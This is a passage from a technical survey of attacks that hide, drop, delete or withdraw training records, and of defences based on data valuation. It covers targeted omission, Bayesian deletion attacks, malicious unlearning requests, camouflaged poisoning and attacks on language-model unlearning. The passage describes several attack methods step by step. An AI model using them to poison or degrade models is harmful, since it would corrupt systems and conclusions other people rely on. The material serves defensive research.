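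| Complete-case attack | All discarded | 0.099 | 0.641 |
| Mean imputation attack | Filled with the mean | 0.791 | 0.811 |
| Mean imputation attack | All discarded | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The attack in the valuation test was designed to work even if every record it touched was removed. Discarding those records would not have made either feature significant, even if a scoring method had identified them perfectly. If the attacker had used the mean imputation attack instead, discarding all the incomplete records would have made both features significant without any scores. Because the outcome depended so much on the choice of attack, we can learn little from the test about how well KNN-Shapley or LAVA can identify tampered records. The paper doesn't report how many of the discarded records had filled-in values.

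In the lender's example, a discard could still help, but only if it included records that the attacker never touched. Discarding just the 40 borrowers with filled-in incomes leaves 40 in each cell and a flat line. To restore the original pattern, the lender would also have to discard about 13 of the low-income borrowers who repaid and 13 of the high-income borrowers who defaulted.

KNN-Shapley may have done something similar on housing. It gives low values to records whose outcomes differ from those of similar validation records. In clean data, houses cost more in richer districts, so expensive houses in poor districts and cheap houses in rich ones would tend to get low values. Discarding them strengthens the link between income and price, but it would do so even in data that nobody had tampered with, and could make income look more important than it is.

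LAVA mainly finds records with unusual features. Filling a gap with the column's mean may make a record look more ordinary than it did before the attack. This could explain the weaker result on wine, though the wine data may also be harder to repair. The researchers tested each method on a different dataset, so the results can't show which explanation is right. They could have run KNN-Shapley on both datasets, since it also works for classification.

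### P-values and coefficient distances

In the test, the p-value indicates whether the data can rule out zero for one coefficient, while the distance measures how close all the coefficients are to the true ones.

With many records, even a small coefficient can be statistically significant. The MICE results on housing show this, since income had a tiny p-value in a model mostly shaped by the attacker. The p-value also does not depend on the coefficient's sign, so a coefficient that wrongly linked richer districts to cheaper houses could pass the test. Koyuncu and colleagues do not report the sign or size of the income coefficient after the discard, which would have been the most useful figure.

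The distance appears to show that the defence failed. If the fitted coefficients are at least six times as far from the truth as from the attacker's target, they are at most a seventh of the way from the target back to the truth.

However, the distance adds up differences between coefficients measured in different units. The absolute differences between the true and target housing coefficients in the paper's tables add up to 3.74, excluding the intercept. The coefficient for the average number of bedrooms accounts for 2.21 of this, and the coefficient for income, the one under attack, for only 0.45. If the defence had fully restored the income coefficient and changed nothing else, the model would be 0.45 from the attacker's target and 3.29 from the truth, a ratio of about 7. The reported ratio of 6 to 7 is therefore compatible with either full recovery of the income coefficient or very little.

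The problem is worse for the wine data. The density coefficient accounts for about 99% of the distance between the true model and the attacker's target, because density has a very narrow range and so a very large coefficient. The alcohol coefficient, which the attacker wanted to remove, accounts for about 0.2%. Converting the features to a common scale before measuring the distance would make it more informative.

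### Missing controls

The 2024 paper compares designed gaps with random gaps, but it doesn't compare discarding records by score with discarding them at random. That second comparison is worth making because Wang and colleagues found that selecting records by Shapley value can do no better than selecting at random. Random discarding would keep the mix of records about the same, so it should leave the income coefficient near zero. The improvement on housing is therefore probably due to the scores, but only a comparison with random discarding could confirm this and measure how much the scores contribute.

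Another useful control would be to apply the same discards to the original data and to data with random gaps. If KNN-Shapley raised the income coefficient by a similar amount in both of these and in the attacked data, the defence would be adding a bias that happened to oppose the attacker's.

The paper doesn't state the size of the clean validation set either. The researchers set aside 20% of the housing and wine data as complete records for auditing the model. A defender with a validation set like that could fit the model to it directly. In the complete wine data, the coefficient for alcohol is about 14 standard errors from zero, and in a fifth of the data it should still be about 6. The defender would see that alcohol matters in the validation set but not in the training data, and would detect the problem without valuation scores. Scores are more useful to a defender whose clean sample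 is too small for this comparison.

Finally, the attacker in the test didn't know about the defence and didn't plan for mean imputation, the method the analyst used to fill gaps. An attacker who had planned for it would have hidden 5.5% of the alcohol entries instead of 14.9%, leaving fewer altered records to find.

The two-level optimisation already simulates the analyst's procedure, so an attacker could add the scoring and discarding to the simulation and learn gaps that still work after records are discarded. They would need a smooth approximation to the cut-off between kept and discarded records, like the ones Koyuncu and colleagues derived for hiding entries, or they could instead penalise gaps that lead to bad scores. In the joint training that Zheng and colleagues studied, a dishonest company inflated its Shapley value by 77% on average and its leave-one-out value by 97%. Nobody appears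 to have tried adapting to the scoring with hidden values, so the success on housing applies only to an attacker who did not expect the defence.

### Hidden values and dropped records

The KNN-Shapley result on housing comes from scoring a dataset that still contained all the tampered records, so it may not hold when an attacker drops them. Koyuncu and colleagues could have imitated record dropping by scoring only the records that remain after complete-case analysis, but they did not try this.

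## Attacks that drop whole records

Dropping a few well-chosen records can flip a single prediction or reverse the conclusion of a published study. Unlike value hiding, this leaves no blanks for the defender to notice. The calculations that pick the records are closely related to data valuation, so both attackers and defenders can use data valuation.

### Targeted omission

Guy Barash and his colleagues introduced the attack in *Learner-Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks* (2020). That study covered only problems with two classes and white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows exactly what model the victim will train. In 2021 Barash and colleagues extended it to more classes and to black-box attacks, in which the attacker lacks that knowledge. The 2021 paper tests three ways of choosing up to k records to drop so that the model gives one input, the target, a particular wrong label:

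- The nearest-neighbour method drops the k records most similar to the target, skipping any that already have the wrong label. It needs no copy of the victim's model, although for deep networks the attacker uses another network to measure similarity.
- The greedy method uses leave-one-out scoring to find the record whose absence most reduces confidence in the correct label, drops it, and repeats until it has dropped k.
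- The genetic method starts with two random sets of k records. In each round it mixes them into new sets, swaps about one record per set for a random one, and keeps the two sets whose removal makes the model most confident in the wrong label.

The greedy method is slow. Choosing 20 records out of 400 takes 7,810 training runs.

Barash and colleagues also prove a theorem about why dropping records works against any sufficiently good learner. Suppose a learning algorithm reliably keeps its error below e, whatever population its training data comes from. The attacker finds a region around the target where examples of the wrong class make up more than e of the whole population, then shifts all of the correct class's probability in that region to the wrong class. The learner's error on the altered population is still below e, but the region makes up more than e of that population and now contains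 only the wrong class. The learner must therefore give the wrong label to at least part of the region.

For example, suppose e is 2% and the region contains 5% of the population from the wrong class and 1% from the correct class. The learner must then give the wrong class's label to points in the region that make up at least 3% of the population. Its error on the original population is at most 3%, so overall accuracy hardly changes.

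The theorem only partly supports the attack. It guarantees wrong labels somewhere in the region, but not at the target, and it requires the region to contain many wrong-class examples. It also doesn't limit how many records the attacker drops, and only the experiments show that a small number can be enough.

In the main test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the researchers took 200 images each of two digits and dropped 20 of the 400. They ran 50 trials for each combination of attack and model. For CIFAR-10 they used 250 images from each of the ten classes, and their budget rule allowed at most 50 omissions.

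| Data | Victim's model | Method | Attacker knows the model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | Small neural network | Genetic | yes | 100% |
| Two digits | Small neural network | Genetic | no | 27% |
| Two digits | Small neural network | Nearest-neighbour | no | 45% |
| Film reviews | Convolutional network | Genetic | yes | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | Nearest-neighbour | no | 15% |
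| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | Nearest-neighbour | no | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Nearest-neighbour | no | 25% |

The genetic method's success rate on digits fell from 100% to 27% when the attacker planned the omissions on a network with 8 neurons per layer and the victim's network had 16. The search evidently finds records that matter to one model. Keeping the model secret therefore helps the defender, but the nearest-neighbour method still worked in 45% of trials.

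On CIFAR-10, Barash and colleagues compare their omission attack with a published benchmark of poisoning attacks. Against MobileNetV2 and VGG11, the poisoning attacks had an average success rate of 8.5%, while omission averaged 14.5%. The targets were random images, so an attacker who could choose among several targets might do better.

Switching to another type of model is not a dependable defence either. Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, resisted 42% of white-box attacks on artificial data but none of those on digits.

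Barash and colleagues claim that data sanitisation can't stop the attack, but they didn't test this by running a defence. They concede that a defender who knows how large the dataset should be may notice the omission. In the digit test, such a defender could count the records and find that 20 were missing, but not which ones.

### Using values to choose what to drop

With two classes, the nearest-neighbour method drops the records closest to the target that share its correct label. Apart from ties, these are the records that KNN-Shapley would rank highest if the target were the only validation point. A defender using that ranking would discard the lowest-ranked records instead.

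Ghorbani and Zou tested Data Shapley in a similar way. They removed records one after another, starting with the most valuable and retraining as they went, and accuracy fell faster than when they followed leave-one-out scores or removed records at random. Wen, Backes and Zhang, in *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (2025), compared models trained on 5,000 high-value records with models trained on 5,000 low-value ones. Accuracy differed by more than 20% when they ranked the records with KNN-Shapley, and by less than 7% with leave-one-out or the newer method Trak.

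A general loss of accuracy would alert a defender who has a validation set. An attacker who wants to change one prediction needs scores specific to that prediction. Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, provide these scores. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output on a chosen input, and fits a weighted sum that predicts this output from the records included in the training subset. Records with large positive weights support the prediction, so an attacker would drop those first.

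### Deleting and duplicating records in Bayesian analysis

Attackers can also aim at a statistical conclusion instead of a prediction. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown parameters θ, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, consider an attacker who can delete or duplicate genuine records but can't alter them. The attacker gives each record xᵢ a whole-number weight wᵢ, where 0 deletes it, 1 leaves it alone and 2 includes it twice. The analyst's posterior is then proportional to:

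prior(θ) × Π p(xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

The attacker decides what posterior they would like the analyst to reach and looks for weights that bring the real one close to it, with at most B changes. For each record they calculate:

gᵢ = average of log p(xᵢ | θ) under the analyst's current posterior − its average under the posterior the attacker wants

If gᵢ is positive, the record fits the analyst's current beliefs better than the beliefs the attacker wants, so deleting it helps the attacker. If gᵢ is negative, duplicating it helps. One of the paper's more effective methods changes one record at a time and recalculates the gᵢ values after each change.

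Carreau and colleagues tried this on a trial of microcredit (small business loans) with 16,560 businesses in Mexico. The original estimate of the effect on profit was −4.71, with a 95% interval that just included zero, so the data gave no good reason to expand the programme. A total of 20 deletions and duplications, 0.12% of the data, changed the estimate to +6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43, which would lead a policymaker to conclude that the loans raise profits.

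That attack used duplication as well as deletion. In a run that allowed only one deletion, the estimate moved only from −4.71 to −3.67. But the attacker also wanted to leave the model's other parameters undisturbed, and so passed over an extreme record whose removal would have shifted the effect much further. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work on the same trial found 15 households whose removal makes the effect significantly positive, so duplication is unnecessary here.

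The attack can target a single coefficient. In a model of Boston house prices fitted to 404 records, 30 changes cut the coefficient for the number of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8 but barely affected the one for house age. The deleted records were mostly expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few, the records that show the link between size and price.

A strong prior gave some protection. When the analyst's prior for the rooms coefficient was tightly concentrated around 3, the attacks left the estimated coefficient at 1.4 to 1.6, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 under weaker priors. The analyst needs a trustworthy source for such a prior, much as the discard defence needs a clean validation set.

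Carreau and colleagues did not test any detection method. They point out that an analyst could remove duplicates but might lose genuine repeated records, and they consider attacks that only delete records far harder to detect.

### How few records can reverse a conclusion

The 15 households come from *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020), which examines whether findings in economics depend on a handful of observations and is not about attackers. Its metric is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to drop to change a conclusion, for example by reversing the sign of an estimate or making it statistically insignificant.

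Trying every combination is impractical. Checking all the ways to drop four records from 400 takes more than a billion reruns, or 33 years at one second each. Broderick and colleagues approximate the answer instead:

1. They calculate how quickly the estimate changes as each record's weight falls, which is the influence formula applied to a coefficient instead of a test loss.
2. They sort the records by this number and add up the largest changes in the desired direction until the predicted total is big enough.
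3. They drop those records and rerun the analysis.

If the conclusion changes in the third step, there is a set of records whose removal reverses it, however rough the first two steps were. A smaller set might also reverse it.

One of their cases is a study of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in the programme, which let researchers compare winners with losers. Among people who enrolled because they had won, Medicaid led to a 9.9 percentage point increase in the share who said their health was not poor. The dataset has 23,741 survey respondents.

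| Aim | Records dropped | Estimate after rerun, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original result | 0 | +9.9 | 1.8 |
| Make it insignificant | 100 (0.43%) | +2.7 | 1.6 |
| Reverse the sign | 155 (0.66%) | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Make the reversed effect significant | 219 (0.94%) | −3.0 | 1.5 |

The original estimate is more than five standard errors from zero, which analysts would normally consider very secure. Broderick and colleagues repeated the exercise for seven health outcomes, with three aims for each. When they reran the analysis, they achieved the aim in 19 of the 21 cases. For the number of days on which poor health did not limit people's activities, dropping ten records made the result insignificant, though the estimate fell only from 1.32 to 1.08.

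Broderick and colleagues show that the largest change from dropping a given share of the data is approximately:

noise × shape

The noise is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of records N. The shape depends mainly on the share of records dropped. When that share is 1%, the shape is about 0.027 if the influence scores follow a normal distribution, and is never more than 0.1. In the normal case, dropping the worst 1% can therefore move an estimate by about 0.027 × √N standard errors, or 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 records and 27 with a million.

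Collecting more data of the same kind reduces standard errors but does not protect against an attacker who can always drop 1% of the records. It does help against an attacker who can drop only a fixed number. Some results are much more vulnerable than others, and some that Broderick and colleagues examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

Simulations by Carreau and colleagues also show that an attack's effect depends on noise. They changed 10 of 100 records in a regression with a true slope of 0.3. The attack had almost no effect when there was very little noise, but it lowered the estimated slope to about 0.05 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

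### When the approximation misses a dangerous set

*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the metric to gene-expression data and notes that the approximation is most accurate when the dropped set is small. Huang and colleagues show that the approximation can fail even for small sets. They tested whether several methods could find, in ordinary linear regression, at most 1% of the data whose removal would reverse a coefficient's sign.

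In linear regression, a record's influence score is its residual, the vertical distance from the fitted line, multiplied by a number that depends on how unusual its features are. In one test, a thousand points follow a line with a slope of −1, and a single stray point lies a million units away on both axes. The stray point pulls the fitted line so close to itself that the slope is nearly +1 and the point's residual is almost zero. Its influence score is therefore also almost zero, so the approximation based on these scores picks a different point to drop, and the slope stays positive.

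Calculating each record's exact leave-one-out effect solves that problem, but it can still miss the influence of a group. When Huang and colleagues replaced the stray point with a cluster of ten, the fitted slope was +0.52, and removing the whole cluster changed it to −0.99. Removing any one of the ten has little effect because the other nine keep the fitted line almost unchanged, so adding up the individual effects badly underestimates the effect of the cluster. Groups of similar poisoned records can escape leave-one-out scoring in the same way.

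The same failure occurred in a real dataset of 65,539 measurements of two genes from the mouse brain. Dropping 172 records (0.26%) changed the coefficient linking the genes from 0.536 to −0.003, but both methods that add up individual effects failed to reverse the sign even when allowed to drop 656 records.

A greedy method passed every test. It drops the record with the largest exact effect, refits the model and repeats, as does Barash and colleagues' greedy attack. On a simulated dataset of 75,000 records with 50 features, it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the influence approximation. Huang and colleagues could defeat it only with artificial datasets built for that purpose, which is reassuring for ordinary research but less so if an attacker supplies the data.

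An analyst who always reruns the analysis without the flagged records will catch every false alarm, but these methods can still miss a set of records whose removal would reverse the conclusion. Finding no such set with the fast approximation is therefore weak evidence that the conclusion is safe.

### Measuring exposure and detecting an attack

A defender can use the metric to decide which conclusions need the most protection. If dropping 15 of 16,500 households can reverse a result, the analyst should make sure that every household reached the dataset. If reversing it would take dropping 5% of them, an attacker would have to remove over 800 households, and someone would be more likely to notice.

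The robustness metric measures what would happen if someone dropped more records from the current data. It doesn't show whether someone has already dropped some, and a successful attack can even improve the score. Suppose nine records have the value +1 and a tenth has the value −12, so their average is −0.3. If an attacker drops the tenth, the average becomes +1. Every remaining record is positive, so no further removal can make the average negative, and the tampered result would get a perfect robustness score.

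### Scores of the remaining records

Dropping records also changes the scores of those that remain. Wen and colleagues calculated KNN-Shapley values for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed the 10,000 most valuable and recalculated the values. To check that the changes were not due to the smaller dataset, they also tried removing the 10,000 least valuable instead. They compared the two cases using the images originally ranked between 10,000 and 20,000, which were present in both.

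Removing the most valuable images raised the values of 99.14% of the others. For removing the least valuable, the paper reports a "45.88% decrease in importance", which probably means that about 46% of the remaining images lost value. A shift in the same direction across nearly every record looks like a promising sign of tampering.

One likely reason for the shift is that KNN-Shapley values add up to the model's performance. The 10,000 most valuable images held more than a proportional share of that total. If performance changes little after their removal, the values of the remaining images must rise to make up most of the lost value.

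The finding depends on comparing each image's value before and after the removal. A defender who receives the data after the attack has only the later values, and can't tell from those alone that they have risen. To use the shift, the defender would also need values from before the attack, for instance from an earlier delivery of the same dataset. But with an earlier copy, they could compare the two lists of records and see which had disappeared.

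Even a suspicious pattern of scores can have more than one explanation. In one example, the model uses only the nearest neighbour, and there is one validation point, labelled A. The training set has six records, and the attacker drops two using the nearest-neighbour method.

| Training record, nearest first | KNN-Shapley value, full data | Value after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5/12 | no score |
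| A | 5/12 | no score |
| B | −1/12 | −1/4 |
| B | −1/12 | −1/4 |
| A | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| A | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

After the attack, the two honest B records have the lowest values. Two false B records inserted in front of two honest A records would produce the same four scores. The defender can see that the B records are causing the error but can't tell from the scores whether someone added them or removed the A records that used to outweigh them.

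As in the lender's example, discarding honest records would correct the prediction. Here, those are the two B records. But with a larger validation set, the B records would also gain value from supporting correct predictions elsewhere, and might no longer rank at the bottom.

A separate trusted sample might be a good enough baseline for the defender. Wen and colleagues scored 1,000 images using all of CIFAR-10, then again using only 10,000 images, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.957. Values therefore seem fairly stable when the reference data is a smaller but fair sample. A defender could score the same records against both the suspect dataset and the trusted sample, then look for groups of records whose values disagree.

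None of these studies tested whether valuation scores can reveal dropped records. Wen and colleagues were studying privacy and removed a fifth of the dataset. An attacker who drops 15 of 16,500 records would probably cause a noticeable change in the scores of only a few similar records, and that change would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

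## Deletion requests made after training

Unlike dropped records, the records named in a deletion request are ones the defender still has, so it can score them before deleting anything. But the defender may not be free to refuse the request. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act both give people a right to erasure, and *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a duty to respond promptly. Deletion requests are also common enough that a malicious one can pass for an ordinary one. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that people sent Google millions of requests to remove links from its search results within five years.

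### Exact and approximate unlearning

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a dataset D and must now delete a set of records F. Machine unlearning aims for:

unlearn(model trained on D, F) ≈ model trained on D without F

Training involves random choices, so formal definitions compare the range of models that each side could produce.

Exact unlearning retrains the model without F. SISA is a form of exact unlearning that takes less compute. It splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs, so a deletion only requires retraining the models whose parts contained F. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead, for example by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on F. Influence unlearning adds up the parameter changes that influence functions predict for removing each record. Fisher unlearning adds random noise to the parameters,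 with less noise where the model's predictions are most sensitive.

Approximate methods can fail even without an attacker. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, deleted a random 5% of the MNIST digits with Fisher unlearning, and accuracy fell to 10.1%, no better than guessing. When they retrained instead, deleting as much as 30% barely changed accuracy.

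Deleting records can harm a model because the records were useful or because the unlearning method damaged the model. Leave-one-out and Shapley values rely on retraining, so they measure only the harm from losing the records.

### Genuine records chosen to do harm

In the simplest malicious request, an attacker asks to delete real training records that they are entitled to withdraw. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 3,000 random sets of ten images from the CIFAR-10 training data and deleted each set from a trained model by gradient ascent. The model's error on the remaining training images was 3.8% after deleting a normal set and 30.9% after deleting the worst one. The choice of images mattered far less with exact retraining. The sets were drawn at random, so an attacker who searched more cleverly might do more damage.

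Jasiorski and colleagues deleted 25 MNIST images from a model with 99.02% accuracy. In one test the images came from a single class, and in the other they were those with the "worst" model outputs.

| Images deleted | Retraining | Fisher unlearning | Influence unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 from one class | 98.87% | 84.36% | 90.16% |
| 25 with the worst outputs | 98.72% | 78.19% | 11.71% |

The difference for Fisher unlearning is within the variation between runs. For influence unlearning, the choice of images seems to have caused a collapse. However, the update formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign to Koh and Liang's, so it would strengthen the effect of the deleted records. This may be a misprint, but if the code used the same sign, the collapse is weak evidence about influence unlearning in general.

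Retraining the model without the 25 worst images lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. A defender who scored those images as a group by leave-one-out would have judged the deletion request harmless, but carrying it out with an approximate method would have removed most of the model's accuracy.

### Scoring requests singly and in batches

Scores for single records can also understate the loss from deleting several. In the lender's original data, the records of the defaulters on 20 thousand and 30 thousand have leave-one-out values of 0 and +0.2. Deleting both leaves no defaulters in the data, so the model predicts that everyone will repay, and accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.4. That loss of 0.6 is three times the sum of the separate scores.

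An attacker who controls both accounts could first withdraw the record worth nothing. The other record's value then rises from +0.2 to +0.6, but a defender who relies on the original scores won't notice. The defender needs to recalculate after each deletion, or score the whole batch:

v(F) = U(D) − U(D without F)

This takes one extra training run, which exact unlearning already requires, so a defender who retrains can test the new model on the validation set before replacing the old one. With approximate unlearning, the defender should apply the method to a copy of the model and test the copy, because v(F) doesn't include any damage the method itself causes.

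Attackers can avoid batch scoring by spreading requests over many accounts and several months. The defender can track the total loss since the last full training run, but honest deletions add to that total too. To judge whether a loss is suspicious, the defender could delete random sets of the same size and see how often they do as much harm. There seem to be no published tests of data valuation for screening deletion requests, so the case for it rests on examples like the lender's.

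### Records that were never in the training set

*Unlearn and Burn* mainly studies requests to delete data that the model never trained on. Unlearning methods usually assume that every record in a request came from the training set. If nobody checks this, an attacker can submit slightly altered images designed so that unlearning them damages what the model learned from other data. With full access to the model and requests of 10 to 100 images, Huang and colleagues cut test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Ordinary deletions left the CIFAR-10 model at about 88%.

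The results are less clear for attackers who can only query the model. The paper's abstract reports 8.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the largest fall in its results table is 38 percentage points, which would leave accuracy at about 50%.

A strict enough membership check can stop this attack. The defender can store a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from each training image, and reject any request whose code doesn't match. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so the check would also reject an honest user's copy that had been saved again as a JPEG. Huang and colleagues tried six checks that allow small differences, and none could block carefully disguised requests without also rejecting many honest ones. By most of these checks, the altered images were closer to the originals than the honest copies were.

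Their alternative is to find the stored training image that most resembles the submitted one and delete that, so the attacker's alterations never enter the calculation. The attacker can still choose which genuine records to delete, and the 30.9% error came from testing that possibility. The defender also has to keep the training data, which valuation requires anyway.

Looking up records is harder in federated learning, where organisations train a model together and each keeps its own data. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that wants a shared credit model to give another bank's customer a low rating. The attacker uses influence functions to find the records in its own data that most affect that customer's rating, then submits deletion requests with altered features. The attack had an 80% success rate with only 0.3% malicious requests. Chen and colleagues report that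 deleting the influential records unaltered was ineffective, which suggests that a membership check would help here too if the server could run one. Their defence shrinks unusually large updates to the shared model.

### Camouflaged poisoning

In 2022 Jimmy Di and colleagues introduced camouflaged poisoning, an insertion attack that the attacker completes with a deletion request. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the attacker contributes poisoned records together with camouflage records that cancel their effect, so the trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks for the camouflage records to be deleted, and the poison takes effect once they are removed.

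A defender who checks for poison only once misses the attack if the deletion request comes after the check. In *ReVeil*, a 2025 paper on concealed backdoors, the provider checks after training, while the camouflage is still in place. The version in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) poisons images that already belong to the class the attacker wants the model to predict, so their labels look correct.

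In a small example of what happens to the scores, the model uses only the nearest neighbour, and the only validation point is the attacker's target input, whose correct label is A.

| Training record, nearest first | Leave-one-out before deletion | Shapley before deletion | Leave-one-out after deletion | Shapley after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (camouflage) | +1 | 5/6 | no score | no score |
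| B (poison) | 0 | −1/6 | −1 | −1/2 |
| A | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Before the deletion, leave-one-out gives the poison the same score as two honest records, because the model is right with or without the poison. Influence functions can miss the poison for the same reason. The poison's Shapley value is already the lowest in the dataset, because it also counts subsets that contain the poison but not the camouflage. But with ten camouflage records instead of one, that value is only −1/132.

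The deletion request is easier to detect than the poison. Leave-one-out gives the camouflage record the highest score, so a defender who scores the record named in the request sees that deleting it would cut accuracy from 1 to 0. With ten camouflage records, each would score zero on its own, and the defender would have to score them as a batch. Rescoring the remaining records after the deletion also gives the poison clearly the lowest score.

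As with ordinary backdoors, all of this depends on having the attacker's target in the validation set.

### Helpful records inserted and withdrawn

Ma and colleagues measured a related attack that uses no poison. The attacker condenses the information in many images into a few synthetic ones, contributes them, and later withdraws them. The main CIFAR-10 test used 100 synthetic images, 0.2% of the data. The developer used amnesiac unlearning, which records the parameter changes from each training batch and subtracts those made by the deleted data. Withdrawing the synthetic images reduced accuracy from 89.52% to 10.25%, compared with 86.01% after withdrawing 100 ordinary images. With three other approximate methods, accuracy after the attack was between 58% and 70%, compared with about 89% after ordinary deletions.

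In that test the attacker knew the whole training set, but an attacker who knew only 2% of it got almost the same result with amnesiac unlearning. Five poison detectors found none of the synthetic images.

Ma and colleagues didn't test any valuation methods, but one of their controls indicates that the synthetic images would have leave-one-out values near zero. A model trained without them reached 89.72% accuracy, so as a group they added almost nothing. Their Shapley values would probably be high, because a model trained only on a few synthetic images did better than one trained on the same number of ordinary images. A defence that discards low-value data would therefore keep them. Retraining would remove the danger, since the other images already contain the same information.

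For developers who can't retrain, Ma and colleagues suggest flagging any record that takes an unusual amount of computation to unlearn, and checking the model against a validation set after each deletion. They did not test either defence.

### Requests to language models

Deletion requests for a language model may name a person, company or other entity instead of a training record. The model's information about an entity can come from many documents, so the defender may have no single record to score.

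*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that deletion requests can damage knowledge that nobody asked to delete. Models store different entities in overlapping internal patterns, so unlearning one can affect another. An attacker can request the deletion of entities that they're allowed to have deleted and whose patterns strongly overlap with those of the real target. The names of these entities usually have little in common with the target's, so someone reading the request wouldn't see the connection.

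The researchers tested two models, two unlearning methods and three subject areas. Another language model scored the accuracy of answers about each entity from 0 to 1.

| Average fall in score | Chosen requests | Random requests of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Target entities, never named | 0.331 | 0.052 |
| Unrelated entities | 0.082 | 0.027 |

In one case, a model that had correctly described Nintendo answered the same question by repeating the word "known". Attackers could cause the damage without seeing inside the target model, by choosing their requests using a smaller model from the same family. The comparison with random requests is slightly imprecise because it matches the number of entities but not how thoroughly the model forgot them.

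The proposed defence resembles scoring a deletion request before honouring it. The provider keeps a list of entities to protect and measures how much their internal patterns in the model overlap with those of the entities in the request. After the deletion, it retrains the model on the protected entities at risk while trying to keep the deleted ones forgotten. The attacker in the tests used the same overlap measure to choose the requests, so the defence was bound to flag every target. How well it works against an attacker who selects entities in another way is unknown.

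### Repair with spare records

Jasiorski and colleagues' method, called healing, holds back some data and uses it to replace deleted records with similar ones. The developer first unlearns the requested records, then trains the model further on the remaining data and the replacements. The method doesn't try to identify malicious requests.

In the test with the 25 worst MNIST images, the experimenters held back 30% of the training data. One more pass through the data raised the Fisher model from 78.19% to 98.71%, almost the same as full retraining. The influence model rose from 11.71% to 74.73% after one pass and 87.73% after five. But randomly chosen replacements raised it to 92.65% after five passes, so similarity can't explain most of the recovery. In tests with less damaging deletions, further training on the remaining data alone sometimes worked best.

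Healing repairs the damage done by an approximate method, but it doesn't stop an attacker from making another deletion request. It also needs spare records of the right kind, which may not exist if the attacker withdraws nearly every example of something rare.

### Valuation that expects deletions

Deletion-robust data valuation (DeRDaVa) accounts for future deletions by averaging a record's value over the datasets that might remain. It addresses a problem of fair payment, since a buyer who pays for a record may later lose it.

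Suppose a model needs at least one of two identical records to get a validation point right. Each record has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/2. Now suppose the first record will certainly stay and the second has a 50% chance of being withdrawn. If both stay, each is worth 1/2. If the second is withdrawn, the first is worth 1 and the second is worth 0. On average, the first is worth 3/4 and the second 1/4, so the supplier whose record is certain to stay earns more.

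These values could help a developer decide which suppliers to rely on, and they reduce what an attacker earns if the developer expects that supplier to leave. But they don't identify malicious requests. The calculation needs a probability for each possible deletion, and an attacker who has behaved like an ordinary supplier gives the developer no reason to assign a high one. The attacker also chooses the most harmful deletions, to which the developer may have assigned very low probabilities.

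### When the law requires the deletion

A high score shows that a record is useful to the model, but the person still has a right to have their data erased, and the score doesn't show bad intent. For example, someone with a rare medical condition may supply one of the few records that help a model recognise it, and may have good reasons to withdraw the record. Li and colleagues assume in their threat model that the provider can't refuse any legitimate request.

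The defender may be freer to refuse a request that falls outside that right. A membership check can show that the organisation never held the submitted data, and a synthetic image of a frog is not obviously anyone's personal data. Requests are much harder to refuse when the attacker controls ordinary people's accounts or withdraws genuine records of their own.

When the defender has to honour a request, scores are more useful for deciding how to delete the data than whether to delete it. If deleting a batch by retraining looks harmless, but approximate unlearning damages a copy of the model, the defender should retrain. If retraining also does a lot of damage, the model needs replacement data. The defender has limited time to decide, because waiting to collect a larger batch delays everyone's deletion. The defender can't score a record again once it has been deleted.

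Repairing a model after unlearning can undo part of the deletion. In Li and colleagues' worst case, unlearning lowered the model's score on the entities requested for deletion from 0.830 to 0.294, but the score rose to 0.585 when the provider restored the protected entities, reversing more than half of the drop. Jasiorski and colleagues similarly describe healing as suited to cases where unlearning meets a formal requirement and is "not a real removal of knowledge from the model".

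Exact unlearning only requires a model that could have been trained without the deleted data, so learning from other people's similar records does not necessarily breach a deletion request. A model retrained from scratch on the remaining and replacement records would meet that standard. A repaired model that was only approximately unlearned may still contain traces of the deleted records, and recovered accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

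## Checks designed to notice missing records

Valuation scores describe only the records a defender has. To notice missing records, the defender also needs information about the records they should have, and the training data alone can't provide it.

### Why gaps don't reveal their cause

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that for any model of values missing not at random, there is a model of values missing at random that fits the visible data equally well. An innocent explanation can therefore always fit the visible data as well as a theory that someone deliberately hid records.

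Suppose a lender has records of 200 loans. The file gives every borrower's income level but lacks 40 of the outcomes.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Outcome blank |
|---|---|---|---|
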